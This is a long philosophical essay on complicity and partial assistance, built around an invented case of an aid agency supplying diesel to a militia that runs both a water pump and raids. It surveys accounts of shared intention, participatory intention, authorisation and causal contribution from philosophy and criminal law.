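# Complicity and limited help: how much to assist when another person's aims may be wrong

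## Helping with what another person intends

A person is complicit in someone else's wrong when their involvement makes them answerable for it. Most people would say that someone who lends a car to a bank robber has something to answer for, even though the lender does not rob the bank. Moral philosophers, Catholic theologians, just war theorists and criminal lawyers have tried to work out what the lender is answerable for, and researchers now face a version of the problem in AI systems that answer requests from strangers. No single theory covers all of these cases. The hardest are mixed cases, in which part of what a person intends is wrong and part is good or harmless, and the helper has to decide how much help to give.

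In an invented case, a militia that controls a town asks an aid agency for 500 litres of diesel. Of this, 200 litres would run the pump that supplies the town's water, and 300 would fuel the trucks that the militia drives on raids against nearby villages. The militia is the *principal*, the one who does, or would do, the wrong that the help serves. The agency is the *helper*, a term that implies no blame here. Its *contribution* is whatever the diesel causally adds, or could add, to the raids. Its *justifying purpose*, the good aim it would give as its reason for helping, is to provide water for the townspeople. Real cases are less clear, because militias lie about how much fuel each use needs, and fuel meant for pumps ends up in trucks. Suppose for now that the agency knows the split and could supply fuel only for the pump.

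Aid workers face choices of this kind. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) discuss the organisations that brought aid to Rwandan refugee camps by working with the militias responsible for the genocide.

### What it takes to share an intention

A natural suspicion about the agency is that it is "in on" the raids. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action at Stanford, has given an account of shared intention that makes this suspicion precise enough to test. He starts from individual planning. A person who plans to visit Boston next month has a partial plan, which she must fill in with means (a ticket) and keep consistent with her other plans. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intention out of the same materials. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if the following hold:

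1. Each intends that the two of them travel there. "Travel together" has a thin sense here, one that would cover two strangers on the same plane, so that the definition does not assume what it sets out to explain.
2. Each intends that the trip come about partly through the other's intention. This excludes a case in which each means to get the other to Boston by throwing him into the trunk of a car.
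3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together, and that each will respond to the other along the way.
4. Each person's intention will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, the third condition fails because one person plans to paint a house green all over and the other plans to paint it purple all over, so they do not share an intention to paint it. The fourth condition addresses a puzzle about the first, which is how anyone can intend something that depends on another person's free choice. Bratman replies that if each will carry on so long as the other does, each can be confident enough that his own intention will help bring about the joint action.

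If the raids are the activity, the agency fails the first of these conditions. Its director intends to deliver diesel and expects that raids will follow, but she does not intend that the agency and the militia raid together. Bratman distinguishes these states of mind in his lecture slides, where intending that we paint the house involves more than intending my own painting in light of what I expect you to do.

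The difference would show if a raid ran into trouble. A traveller who intends that we get to Boston, and who knows that you cannot manage your luggage, is under rational pressure to help you, because your getting there is part of what he intends. The director is under no such pressure if a militia truck breaks an axle on the way to a village. She can be delighted by the breakdown without being inconsistent in having delivered the fuel. This remains true even if she and the commander adjust to one another's movements, for instance by timing a delivery around a checkpoint. Pedestrians on a crowded sidewalk also adjust to one another, but that does not mean they are walking together (an example that Bratman takes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert).

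This does not prove that the director has no shared intention with the raiders, because Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. But anyone who claims that she shares their intention would have to point to some other feature of her mind that steers her towards the raids, and the case describes none. Gilbert's rival theory also seems to imply that she does not share it. Gilbert holds that a shared activity starts only when each party openly expresses readiness to commit jointly to it, and the director has expressed no such readiness about the raids.

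The director stays out of the raid because of what she intends to do, not because her motives are good. Suppose one of her drivers agrees to guide the trucks to a village because the commander has promised safe passage for a medical convoy in return. Only the driver's reason is decent, but the two now share an intention to carry out the raid. Bratman explicitly allows participants to have different reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of legislators from rival parties who pass a law together, each for reasons the other finds unacceptable.

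The agency and the militia probably still share some intention. They have presumably agreed on a time and place for the handover, and Lepora and Goodin regard reaching an agreement as plainly a joint action. So the director and the commander may well share an intention to transfer the fuel on Tuesday morning, but none about what the trucks do on Wednesday. A claim that two parties share an intention is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what they intend to do.

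Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, confines his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, such as two people singing a duet. A militia and an aid agency both have chains of command, so treating them as one commander and one director is a simplification. Salomone-Sehr (2023) presents a deeper challenge in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, arguing that people can act together without sharing any intention. In his example, each dancer in a ballet company under an authoritarian choreographer intends only to stick to her own role, and one of them would happily perform alone. They are still giving a performance together because a common plan explains why their movements fit. Similarly, if the commander's plan for the raid assigns the agency the step of supplying diesel, and the agency supplies it because he asked,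 the agency is arguably acting together with the raiders without intending to. So even if the director doesn't share the militia's intention under Bratman's conditions, whether she is taking part in the raid depends on which account of acting together is right.

### Four questions about one delivery

Criminal law gives a further reason not to limit complicity to cases of shared intention. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, describes a case he calls Guardian Devil. A woman with a grudge against a bank sees it being robbed and notices a patrol car approaching. She pretends to need help, the police stop for her, and the robbery succeeds. She and the robbers have the same goal, but they don't intend to pursue it together and cannot be acting jointly, because the robbers never learn that she exists. Under Anglo-American law, she is still an accessory.

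So the agency could be complicit in the raids without being a party to them. Deciding whether it is complicit, and what would follow if it were, requires separate answers to four questions that people tend to confuse.

For Lepora and Goodin, whether a helper is involved in a wrong at all depends on whether the helper's act could contribute causally to it. Supplying the 300 litres for the trucks clearly could, but supplying the 200 litres for the pump could not, assuming they stay in the pump.

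Lepora and Goodin judge how blameworthy a helper is by what she could and should have known when she acted, how bad the principal's wrong was, and how much she contributed to it. They hold that a person can be involved in a wrong without being to blame. In an example from *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame, because he was coerced. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds instead that one becomes an accomplice only by performing a contributing action and that performing such an action is always blameworthy. On his view, anyone who excuses the teller seems to have to deny that he was an accomplice. The disagreement is partly over the word "accomplice", since both sides can say that the teller opened the vault and that nobody should blame him for it.

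Whether helping is permissible depends on the alternatives. Lepora and Goodin argue that complicity comes in degrees and may even be the right course on balance, so showing that help would be complicit does not settle the matter.

Lepora and Goodin do not list "How much help is permissible?" as a separate question, and one could treat it as the question of permissibility with more options. But adding options can change the answer. Suppose that the agency compares sending 500 litres of fuel with sending none, and that without the pump people will drink from the river and some will die. Sending 500 may then be the better choice, depending on how much harm the raids would do. If the agency can also send 200, sending 500 is plainly not the best choice, because 200 gives the town the same water without fuelling any raids. An agency that asks only whether to help or refuse may therefore be right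 to help but still send 300 litres too many.

Lepora and Goodin open their book with a real exchange in which these questions need separate answers. After a medical information session in a war-torn country, a young soldier asked the speaker whether he should use condoms when committing rape. The speaker said yes. If the soldier was going to rape a woman anyway, a condom would at least spare her an infection or an unwanted pregnancy. But did the answer make the speaker complicit in rape? Would it have been better to lie about condoms, in the hope of deterring him, or to say nothing? One can be fairly sure that "yes" was the least bad reply and still be unsure whether giving it involved the speaker in the rape and, if so, how much blame the speaker deserved.

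### Wrong in one respect

Philosophers call an act a *pro tanto* wrong, from the Latin for "to that extent", if it is wrong in one respect but possibly justified once everything is weighed. Lepora and Goodin argue that complicity is such a wrong, because contributing to someone else's wrong remains wrong in itself even though it may be the right thing to do if nothing else will achieve some greater good. Suppose the commander will shut off the pump unless the agency sends him 500 litres. If the agency rightly sends them, it has still fuelled the raids, and that counts against what it did.

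One might object that this is a confusing way to talk. If the agency did the best thing open to it, and wanted only to supply water, why say that it did anything wrong? Lepora and Goodin answer that it is better to admit the wrong than to deny it on the grounds that one's intentions were pure, and that ignoring either the wrong or its justification does the agency an injustice. There is also a practical argument on their side. If fuelling the trucks were simply fine once justified, the agency would have no reason to go on looking for a way to supply the pump alone. If it is wrong in one respect, the reason against it survives the decision, and the agency should cut the delivery as soon as it can. (A critic could reach the same advice by pointing to the harm that the raids do. That harm gives everybody a reason to want the raids stopped, however, and the agency seems to have a further reason,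 which is that its own fuel is in the trucks.)

### More than complicity, and less

Joint wrongdoing is more serious than complicity. In a précis of the book (2017), Lepora and Goodin call people who carry out a wrong together *co-principals*, and hold that each bears full responsibility for the result, much as each partner in a business is liable for all of the firm's debts. The driver who guides the trucks to the village is a co-principal, as are the lookout and the getaway driver in a bank robbery. A complicit helper makes a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. The distinction affects legal outcomes less than one might expect. Bazargan-Forward explains that complicity is a way of becoming liable for another person's crime, rather than a separate crime, and that courts may punish the accomplice as though she had committed it.

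Condoning a wrong is less serious than contributing to it. If the director publicly forgives the militia for last month's raid, she may deserve criticism, but she has not contributed to the raid, which was already over. Lepora and Goodin point out, however, that condoning a wrong may help to sustain a practice, and so contribute to later wrongs. If the commander takes her forgiveness as a sign that the agency will keep quiet next time, and raids again because of it, her words have contributed to the new raid even though the agency supplied no fuel for it.

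### Where complicity might lie

If the agency sent all 500 litres, knowing about the raids but not wanting them, its position would be the hardest to classify. Lawyers disagree about this kind of helper. Some hold that an accomplice must act with the purpose that the crime succeed, others that knowingly enabling it is enough. Philosophers disagree too, and *Making Sense of Complicity* (2026), a survey in the journal Philosophy Compass, traces their disputes to three questions: which cases count as complicity, what follows from it morally, and what grounds it. According to the survey, disputes over the first question are relatively tractable, while those over the other two are fundamental.

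On the matter of grounds, one answer is that complicity lies in the helper's intention. Christopher Kutz defends a version of it on which a *participatory intention*, an intention to do one's own part in a group's act, can make a person complicit even if her part makes no difference to the outcome. The opposing answer is that complicity lies in the contribution. John Gardner, in *Complicity and causality*, argues that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without making a difference to it, and Lepora and Goodin regard knowing contribution as enough for complicity without any shared purpose, although their formula for blame includes shared purpose as a separate factor. Catholic moral theology supplies a third answer, a judgment that treats intention and contribution separately. (These do not exhaust the options. Salomone-Sehr, in *Complicity*, a talk on the subject, rejects both intention and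 causal contribution as requirements, and appeals to the idea of a wrongful plan instead.)

Two variations on the diesel case show how much the first two answers differ. In one, a warehouse clerk who hates the villagers adds a ten-litre can to the militia's share to help with the raids, but the can is never opened. In the other, the director loathes the raids but sends the full 500 litres because splitting the order would mean a week of paperwork, and the militia's trucks use all 300 litres of its share. If complicity depends on intention, only the clerk is complicit. If it depends on contribution, the director is complicit and the clerk may not be, though Lepora and Goodin could still find a case against him because they count potential contributions as well as actual ones.

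## The view that complicity lies in sharing the intention

Nobody opened the warehouse clerk's can of fuel, so if he is complicit in the raids, it must be because of something other than what he caused. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that a person can be complicit in a wrong that would have happened in just the same way without him. He bases this claim on a theory from his 2000 book, which Jensen (2018), in *Complicity and the responsibility dilemma*, summarises and then argues against.

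A participatory intention has two components, a role for the individual and an end for the group. The clerk intends to add a can of fuel as his share of the raids, meaning whatever task he ought to perform if the raids are to succeed. When several people act on such intentions and their ends overlap, Kutz regards each of them as an author of what the group does. His account requires less than Bratman's account of shared intention. The clerk need not know the raiders, fit his plans to theirs or expect any response from them, so the theory can cover armies and large firms, most of whose members never meet.

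A person may do her part in a group's project by helping it along, following the group's norms, or expressing her membership, so her part does not have to be useful. A voter, for example, may express that she belongs to a political community.

### Harms that would have happened anyway

In a case Jensen adapts from Kutz, five gang members volunteer to shoot a prisoner they know to be innocent. All five fire, but because of a mix-up one of the cartridges is a practice round with no bullet. Most people would blame all five for the death, although one of them contributed nothing to it. The other four are also hard to blame on causal grounds, because for each of them, the prisoner may well have died even if he had not fired. If a person is responsible only for what would have gone differently without him, it seems that nobody is responsible for the death.

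Philosophers call a harm of this kind *overdetermined*, because its causes are more than enough to produce it. Bazargan-Forward describes a larger case, Assassination Fund, in which a villain asks criminals for donations towards hiring a hitman. He receives hundreds of small sums, which add up to far more than the hitman costs. No single donation is necessary, and some of the money may never be spent. On Kutz's theory, each donor is accountable for the killing regardless of whose money paid the hitman, because each gave her money as her part in having someone killed.

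One could say instead that a donor whose money stayed in the barrel is guilty only of trying to have a man killed, which is still serious. But then the victim's family could blame some donors for the killing itself and not others, depending on which banknotes the villain happened to pick up first.

### Help that could have mattered

In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz looks for the same pattern in criminal law. Accomplices often join in crimes that would have happened without them. John Gardner responds that they still make a difference, while Kutz argues that they don't have to make a difference to be complicit.

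Kutz's main example is a 1987 New Zealand case in which a man named Larkin overheard people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. By his own account, he decided to stand watch outside, ready to shout if the police arrived, but he told nobody, and when the police did arrive somebody else shouted. The appeal court found that the burglary was already over when Larkin got there, which made him an accessory after the fact rather than an accomplice. If he had arrived in time and a confederate had still shouted a split second before he could, Kutz thinks Larkin would have been an accomplice to the burglary, even though his readiness to shout was only a potential cause and his presence changed nothing.

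Kutz rejects the argument that Larkin changed something because a burglary with a man on guard is a different event from a burglary without one. By that reasoning, he argues, someone who gives a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one also changes something, since the murder becomes a different event, even though the shirt has no bearing on the killing.

More plausibly, Larkin improved the burglars' chances. An Alabama court reasoned this way in 1894 about Judge Tally, whose brothers-in-law had set out to kill a man named Ross. Tally telegraphed an operator to tell him not to deliver a message warning Ross. The court held that it was enough for such help to have deprived Ross of "a single chance of life", even if nobody could show that he would have taken it. Kutz agrees that Tally was complicit, but denies that removing a chance of escape is the same as causing a death. He tests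 whether help was a cause by asking whether the killers would still have killed without it. If Tally had given them a spare rifle in case theirs jammed, the rifle would have been a cause only if theirs did jam. Encouragement fits the causal view even less well, because under the common law the principal need only take in the encouraging words for the person who said them to be complicit. The principal may already have made up his mind, or may even think less of the idea because of who is encouraging him.

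Causation still matters in Kutz's theory, but at the level of kinds of conduct rather than individual acts. Lawmakers have reason to forbid kinds of conduct that tend to make crime more likely, such as supplying tools or keeping watch. If someone does such a thing with the right state of mind, it is enough that the help could have contributed to the crime, and nobody has to show that it did. Kutz interprets "could have" broadly. If a break in the wire had stopped Tally's telegram and the brothers had killed Ross anyway, Kutz would still favour convicting Tally of murder, as the Model Penal Code (a model statute for American states) allows.

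Kutz was thinking of the US government lawyers who, after the attacks of September 2001, wrote memoranda arguing that legal protections against torture did not cover large categories of detainees. Officials might well have abused detainees without this advice, perhaps in greater secrecy. Kutz still holds the lawyers complicit, because the memoranda encouraged the abuse, gave cover for it, and could have affected whether it took place.

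He thinks that the argument applies even more strongly to moral responsibility, since we blame people for the attitudes they express as well as for the harm they do. This step is open to doubt, because one can blame the clerk for the vicious attitude his can certainly expresses without holding him answerable for what the raiders did to a village. Kutz expects some readers to stop there. The overdetermined cases give them a reason to go further, but that reason is weaker in the clerk's case than in the firing squad's. Denying that anyone answers for the firing squad's killing looks absurd, whereas the raiders still answer for the raids even if the clerk does not.

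### Wanting the principal to keep his plan

Suppose that a getaway driver takes his fee in advance and does not care whether the burglary succeeds. If guards approached the house, he would do nothing to get the burglars past them. Most people would still call him an accomplice, but it is hard to say that he intends the burglary. Girgis (2013), in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability*, uses the case to argue that lawyers who debate purpose and knowledge have examined the wrong part of the helper's mind. Girgis looks at his stance towards the principal's *plan*, and proposes two conditions:

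1. The helper intends that the principal form or keep, however briefly, an intention to commit the crime.
2. The helper neither intends nor expects that the principal will fail to commit it.

The driver meets the first condition because he earns his fee only if a burglar wants a getaway. If the burglar had wavered a few days earlier, the driver would have had reason to persuade him to go ahead. A cashier who sells a hammer to a man she believes is a burglar does not meet it, because she wants to make a sale and would do nothing to keep him from abandoning the break-in. The second condition excludes from complicity someone who encourages a serial killer to attempt one last murder so that the guards can catch him.

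Girgis defends these conditions by asking why the principal himself deserves punishment. He answers that it is largely because of the principal's guilty mind, the intention that shows how little weight he gives the reasons against the crime. Someone who wants the principal to have this intention, and expects nothing to stop it from leading to a crime, shows much the same disregard. Girgis assumes a criminal law that punishes people according to their culpability, and does not try to show that accomplice liability is good.

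The contrast between the driver and the cashier faces an obvious difficulty. The cashier also needs her customer to have some use for a hammer, and the driver might be just as happy to take his customer to the baths. Girgis concedes that one can adjust the details to make the two cases alike. But he replies that in ordinary circumstances most uses for a hammer are lawful, while most uses for a secret getaway are not. A helper is more likely to want the principal to have a criminal plan when the help is more crucial to a crime and less useful for anything else.

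### Authorising someone to act

Bazargan-Forward thinks that most helpers' responsibility can be explained without a special theory of complicity. Suppose a man asks a friend to kill his enemy, believing there is a 60 per cent chance that the friend will do it. He could instead have built a killing machine that works 60 per cent of the time. If the enemy dies, the man is responsible in both cases because he culpably caused a death. Someone who supplies a robber with a gun is likewise responsible for culpably causing harm.

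Assassination Fund does not, because no donor's money made the difference. For cases like this, Bazargan-Forward appeals to authorisation. If one person agrees to act on another's behalf, the second can become answerable for what the first foreseeably does in carrying out the agreement, whether or not the agreement caused it. He illustrates this with a disabled man who asks a friend to clean his front yard. She agrees. Later she drives past an ugly yard, not knowing that it is his, cleans it because she cannot stand the sight of it, and recklessly damages the neighbours' orchids. Bazargan-Forward holds that the man owes the neighbours compensation, although his request had nothing to do with why she stopped. (Not everyone will agree. One might think that she was acting for herself that afternoon.)

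The villain has promised to hire a hitman if enough money comes in, and each donor accepts that promise by donating. If he spent the money on something else, the donors would have a complaint against him. Bazargan-Forward thinks this is enough to establish a weak form of authorisation, even though the donors seem a long way from employing the villain. Authorisation is stronger when both sides think of one as acting for the other, when more is at stake, and when the agreement is firmer. The stronger it is, the wider the range of acts the authoriser answers for and the more severe the consequences she may have to bear.

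### A common plan without a shared intention

Salomone-Sehr explains acting together by a common plan rather than by the shared intention that others appeal to. On his account, people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps explain why they jointly conform to it. He defines a plan as a description of a set of actions, the purposes they serve and how they depend on one another. The explanatory condition excludes coincidences. If two strangers each decide at random that both of them should jump at noon, and both do, they have followed the same plan but have not jumped together.

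Salomone-Sehr's ballet dancers are a problem for Kutz as well as for Bratman, because the dancer who would happily perform alone doesn't intend to contribute to a group performance. Salomone-Sehr also counts the British prisoners who build the bridge over the River Kwai as acting together with their Japanese captors. Since they build it under threat, it would be rash to infer from their acting together that they are to blame for it. He offers his account as a theory of shared agency, not of complicity.

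### How much fuel?

On all of these theories, a person's involvement does not depend on how much help he gives. If the clerk had added one litre, or a hundred, he would still have added it as his share of the raids, and a donor who gives five dollars to the assassination fund authorises the killing just as one who gives five hundred does. A participant who has second thoughts cannot partly withdraw by halving his help. Girgis cites the Model Penal Code's defence for accomplices who withdraw, which requires them to end their involvement before the crime and also to deprive their help of all effect, warn the police in time or make some other proper effort to prevent the offence. The clerk could take the can back or raise the alarm, but pouring out half of it would not be enough.

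Suppose the director sends 200 litres for the pump. She intends to do her part in supplying water, but not in the raids. She would be glad if the commander gave up raiding, so she does not meet Girgis's first condition. If she has authorised the militia to do anything, it is to run a pump. (If its men carelessly flooded a house while running it, Bazargan-Forward might think that she bears some responsibility.) Salomone-Sehr's account is based on the commander's plan instead of her state of mind, but it also clears her if no step in the raids depends on the pump. On all four approaches, she can help with the good part of what the militia wants without joining in the rest. This result does not depend on the number of litres, so she would be no more involved if she had overestimated the pump's needs and sent 250.

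The director who sends all 500 litres to avoid a week of paperwork is a much harder case for these theories. She neither intends to do her part in the raids nor wants the commander to keep planning them, so she isn't complicit under Kutz's test or Girgis's. There are several ways to soften this result. According to Salomone-Sehr, Kutz suggests at one point in his book that a knowing contribution might be enough for shared activity. Salomone-Sehr objects that heavy coffee drinkers who know that they are depleting water supplies where coffee grows would then count as acting together. Girgis would consider a separate offence for people like the director, such as knowingly giving material support to a serious crime without a proportionate reason. Bazargan-Forward could hold her responsible in the ordinary causal way. On each of these approaches, what she did wrong has more to do with where the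 fuel went than with what she intended. An intention theory therefore needs help to explain why sending 500 litres is worse than sending 200, although it can explain why the clerk is worse than he looks.

This view can, however, treat the amount as evidence of intention. A wish to supply water easily explains a delivery that matches the pump's needs, but another 300 litres needs a further explanation. The paperwork is one explanation, though a poor one. If the director could have split the order without any trouble and had still sent the full amount, people would reasonably start to wonder what she wanted from the raiders. This applies Girgis's point about hammers and getaways to quantities.

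Now suppose that the commander does not care about the town's water and runs the pump only because the agency gives him fuel for his trucks in return. If he lost interest in raiding, he would no longer need the fuel, and the pump would stop. The director is then in much the same position as the getaway driver, because what she wants depends on someone else keeping a criminal plan. On Girgis's test, whether she intends that the commander keep his plan depends on what she would do if he wavered. If she would look for something else to offer him, such as food, she does not intend it. If she would urge him to go on raiding so that the pump kept running, she does, and she is complicit even though all she ultimately wants is water. She would still be complicit if she bargained him down from 300 litres of fuel to 150.

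### Soldiers who contribute little

Bazargan-Forward had earlier made more drastic use of participatory intentions in *Complicitous Liability in War* (Bazargan 2013), which is about why it is permissible to kill soldiers who fight for an unjust cause. The just war theorist Jeff McMahan holds that these soldiers lose their right not to be attacked because they are responsible for contributing to an unjust threat. Seth Lazar objects that many soldiers contribute very little. One study of the Second World War, whose methods later drew criticism, concluded that only 15 to 25 per cent of Allied riflemen who could have fired at an exposed enemy did so. Many civilians contribute about as much to a war as an ineffective soldier does, by paying taxes and voting. If such small contributions are enough to make a person liable to attack, a great many civilians are legitimate targets. Otherwise, so many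 soldiers are exempt that hardly any war could be fought justly. Lazar calls this the *responsibility dilemma*.

Bazargan's solution starts with a case in which bank robbers plan to kill the witnesses. One recruit is supposed to keep watch from a balcony above the bank, but she falls asleep and contributes nothing. Several blocks away, a woman with a rifle overhears the plan on her radio. She can stop the murders only by shooting the lookout, whose fall into the street will make the getaway driver call off the robbery. Bazargan thinks the woman may shoot the lookout, although it would be wrong to shoot an uninvolved person on the same balcony. On this view, the lookout is liable because she has taken on a role in the robbery, just as an ineffective soldier is liable because he has taken on a role in the war.

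Kutz requires an intention to contribute to what the group does, whereas Bazargan requires only an intention to act in a role whose *function* is to contribute. A soldier who cares only about his pay therefore meets Bazargan's requirement. Bazargan also grades liability by the prominence of the role, which depends on how much a person in that role is supposed to contribute. An ineffective soldier can then be liable to defensive killing when a taxpayer is not, even if their actual contributions are equal. Soldiers who serve under threat of long imprisonment or worse are not liable on this basis, but they remain liable for any substantial contribution they actually make.

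Roles make it harder to help with only the good part of a project. In another of Bazargan's examples, two soldiers carry a wounded prisoner of war to safety while six others lay down covering fire. The two groups have different tasks, but all eight are taking part in the rescue, and through it in the war. If the war has both just and unjust aims, Bazargan holds every willing soldier liable for the unjust ones, although killing such a soldier may still be wrong if it would set back the just aims too much. Similarly, if running the pump and raiding the villages are both ways of holding the district, and the agency has become the militia's fuel supplier, even a director who sends exactly 200 litres might be slightly involved in the raids. She can answer that her agency took on a role only in a water project. How convincing this is depends on the arrangement, and she would do better to deliver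 the fuel to the pump house than to the militia's depot.

Jensen denies that an intention with no causal effect can make anyone liable to defensive killing. He suspects that readers of the robbery case tacitly assume that the lookout has an effect. The other robbers presumably feel safer with someone on the balcony, and it is hard to see why the mastermind would recruit a lookout who made no difference to her. He therefore changes the case so that everyone, including the lookout, knows beforehand that she will sleep through the robbery, and her presence makes nobody more willing to go ahead. Jensen finds it hard to believe that anyone may now shoot her. If she still seems liable, he suggests, it is because she failed to call the police when doing so could have prevented harm.

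He treats the firing squad similarly. A gunman who does not know about the practice round is liable because he has made it reasonable for people to expect him to kill. A gunman who does know is no more liable than if he were holding a wooden stick.

These revised cases show less than Jensen claims, because they remove the intention to help as well as the causal effect. A lookout who is certain that she will be asleep cannot really intend to keep watch, and a gunman who knows that his rifle is harmless cannot intend to help kill someone with it. Kutz could accept both verdicts and attribute them to the missing intention. In the original firing squad case, Jensen holds the gunman liable even though his shot had no effect on the death. He calls this causal responsibility for a threat, but by "threat" he means that it is reasonable to expect harm. This is fairly close to Kutz's requirement that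 the help could have contributed.

Jensen's argument about soldiers is harder to answer. Bazargan says little about what makes a role prominent beyond how much it is designed to contribute, and he offers the cost of training a soldier as evidence that the soldier's role is prominent. Jensen replies that training matters only because it usually makes people more effective. If a gang had spent millions on training a lookout whom everyone expected to be asleep, the training would not make her more liable. If soldiers and civilians contribute about equally, as Bazargan concedes to Lazar that many of them do, roles cannot distinguish the two groups unless something other than contribution makes a role prominent.

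Bazargan might reply that people who actually contribute equally can still differ in how much one could have expected them to contribute. Even on the wartime figures, a rifleman who came upon an exposed enemy had about one chance in five of shooting at him, and few taxpayers are ever in a position to shoot at an enemy. This might well separate most soldiers from most civilians. But the difference would be in the size of their expected contributions, and their intentions would be evidence only that they had agreed to make those contributions.

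## The view that complicity lies in the contribution

The novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn wrote that a courageous person can at least refuse to take part in a lie. The lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but it need not come through him. The remark seems to divide morality into two parts, one about improving the world and the other about keeping one's hands clean of wrongs that will happen anyway. In *Complicity and causality*, Gardner asks how the second part could work. If a wrong would have happened in just the same way without me, how did it come through me? He can find no answer, and concludes that a person takes part in someone else's wrong only by contributing to it causally. (He leaves aside people who become involved afterwards, such as a company that profits from infrastructure built by slaves. The company may be doing wrong, but it did not help to bring the slavery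 about.)

### Acting through a principal

This conclusion seems to make every accomplice a principal. Someone who hires a hitman causes a death, and if causing a death is the same as killing, the client is a second killer. Gardner replies that killing means causing a death in a way that does not go through someone else's killing. A parent who leaves a toddler locked in the house without food for a month has killed her. A parent who fails to stop someone else from poisoning the toddler may have contributed to her death, but the poisoner killed her.

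Gardner calls such actions *nonproxyable*, a term he borrows from the legal scholar Sanford Kadish, because nobody can perform them through another person. Torturing, enslaving and coercing are further examples. He thinks there are so many of them because each of us answers for our own actions, which include our contributions to what other people do. The director does not raid any villages, but she does deliver the fuel, and if it helps the raiders, she has to justify or excuse delivering it.

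Only the raiders can refrain from raiding, but this leaves open how much the director should care whether they do. Similarly, if an author promises to submit a paper, only she can keep the promise, but her friends may have just as much reason as she has to see that she keeps it. Some philosophers think that people should care more about avoiding their own wrongs than about preventing other people's. Gardner is inclined to disagree, and his view seems to make nearly everyone an accomplice to wrongs they could have prevented. He avoids that result by pointing out that people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs and would waste their efforts trying to police everybody else. So failing to prevent a wrong sometimes makes someone an accomplice, but often it does not.

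The hardest case for Gardner is help that the principal did not need. A man lends tools to a burglar who would have got into the house without them. Gardner agrees with English law that the lender is complicit only if the tools helped. If the burglar never used them, the lender tried and failed to assist, which may be wrong but is not complicity, just as attempted murder is not murder. (The warehouse clerk's unopened can of fuel seems to be a failed attempt of this kind.) But even if the burglar did use the tools, the loan did not increase the number of burglaries. Gardner argues that the lender is responsible anyway, but he assumes that the lender made some causal contribution and does not explain what it was.

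### Larger and smaller contributions

Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, tries to supply the explanation. He thinks Gardner is on the right track, but that separating "causing" a death from "contributing" to one is ad hoc without an independent account of the difference. His own account starts from the fact that events often cause things together. If three philosophers vote unanimously for a new head of their faculty, no single vote is necessary or sufficient for the result, but any two are jointly sufficient. In general, Kaiserman holds, several events collectively cause an outcome if they were jointly sufficient for it in the circumstances and no smaller group of them was. Each of them contributes to causing it.

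Suppose a trader sells a gun to a man who she knows wants to kill someone, and he does. The sale was not sufficient for the death, since the buyer could have lost the gun or changed his mind. Together with his intentions and his resourcefulness, it may have been. The trader therefore contributed to causing the death, whereas pulling the trigger caused it. (Strictly speaking, the trigger was not sufficient either, because the gun might have jammed. Kaiserman answers that causal claims hold certain background conditions fixed, and that the law's do not usually leave the working of the gun open.)

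This gives Kaiserman a reply to Kutz, who regards Judge Tally's interference with the warning telegram as redundant. If the telegram would have given Ross a chance of escape, the killers' efforts were not sufficient without Tally's help, so his help was not redundant. Kaiserman's reply seems right, but it depends on which background conditions we hold fixed. Someone who knew exactly where Ross was and how fast the brothers were riding might have been able to say that Ross would die with or without the telegram. Kaiserman accepts that how to choose the right background conditions is an important question, but only partly answers it.

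He also thinks that contributions come in degrees. It makes no sense to say that Terry Pratchett authored *Good Omens* "a lot", but it makes perfect sense to say that he contributed more to it than his co-author Neil Gaiman did, or less. Kaiserman's measure of a contribution is roughly how close it came to being sufficient for the outcome, compared with the other causes:

degree of contribution = probability of the outcome given this cause ÷ the sum of its probabilities given each of the causes

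Suppose the militia is determined to raid a village and needs both fuel and a guide who knows the road. Fuel is easy to buy, so once the militia has a guide, the chance of a raid is 0.8. Guides are rare, so once it has the agency's diesel, the chance is only 0.2. The diesel's degree of contribution is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.2, and the guide's is 0.8. If fuel were scarce and guides were common, the figures could be reversed.

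Oddly, the degrees of contribution on this measure always add up to one. Suppose one also counts the mechanic who keeps the trucks running, and puts the chance of a raid given his work at 0.5. If the other two figures stay the same, the diesel's share falls to about 0.13, although the fuel is as useful to the raiders as before. This is in tension with Kaiserman's view that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided among wrongdoers. But his main claim does not depend on the formula. He holds that, other things being equal, a person is more responsible for a harm the more she contributed to causing it, and he allows that there may be other ways to measure contributions.

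The criminal law mostly ignores these differences when it decides who is guilty. Kaiserman cites cases in which courts treated people as guilty of theft for holding a thief's baby while he emptied a cash register, and of making bootleg liquor for bringing the bootlegger his lunch. Judges can often consider the size of the contribution when sentencing, but in England anyone guilty of murder receives a life sentence, even if their help was trivial. According to a 2010 report on public attitudes in England and Wales, nearly 80 per cent of people thought a murder charge inappropriate for someone who helps or encourages a killer. Kaiserman wants to replace accomplice liability with new crimes of contributing to a harm, with longer sentences for larger contributions.

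On this proposal, it doesn't matter in itself that a contribution works through somebody else's choice. Kaiserman compares helpers with two people who independently sabotage a car. One cuts the brakes, the other disconnects the steering wheel, and the driver dies in a crash that neither act would have caused alone. Each saboteur is partially responsible for the death, just as the gun trader is. Blomberg similarly argues that a man who brings about a killing through another free agent is not, for that reason alone, less to blame than one who uses a gun. The other agent's involvement matters in other ways, most obviously in that he is to blame too.

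Gardner thinks there is a moral difference between principals and accomplices, but he can accept that a client is as blameworthy as the hitman he hires while insisting that only the hitman is a killer. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. For someone deciding how much help to give, the amount of blame probably matters more than what the wrong is called.

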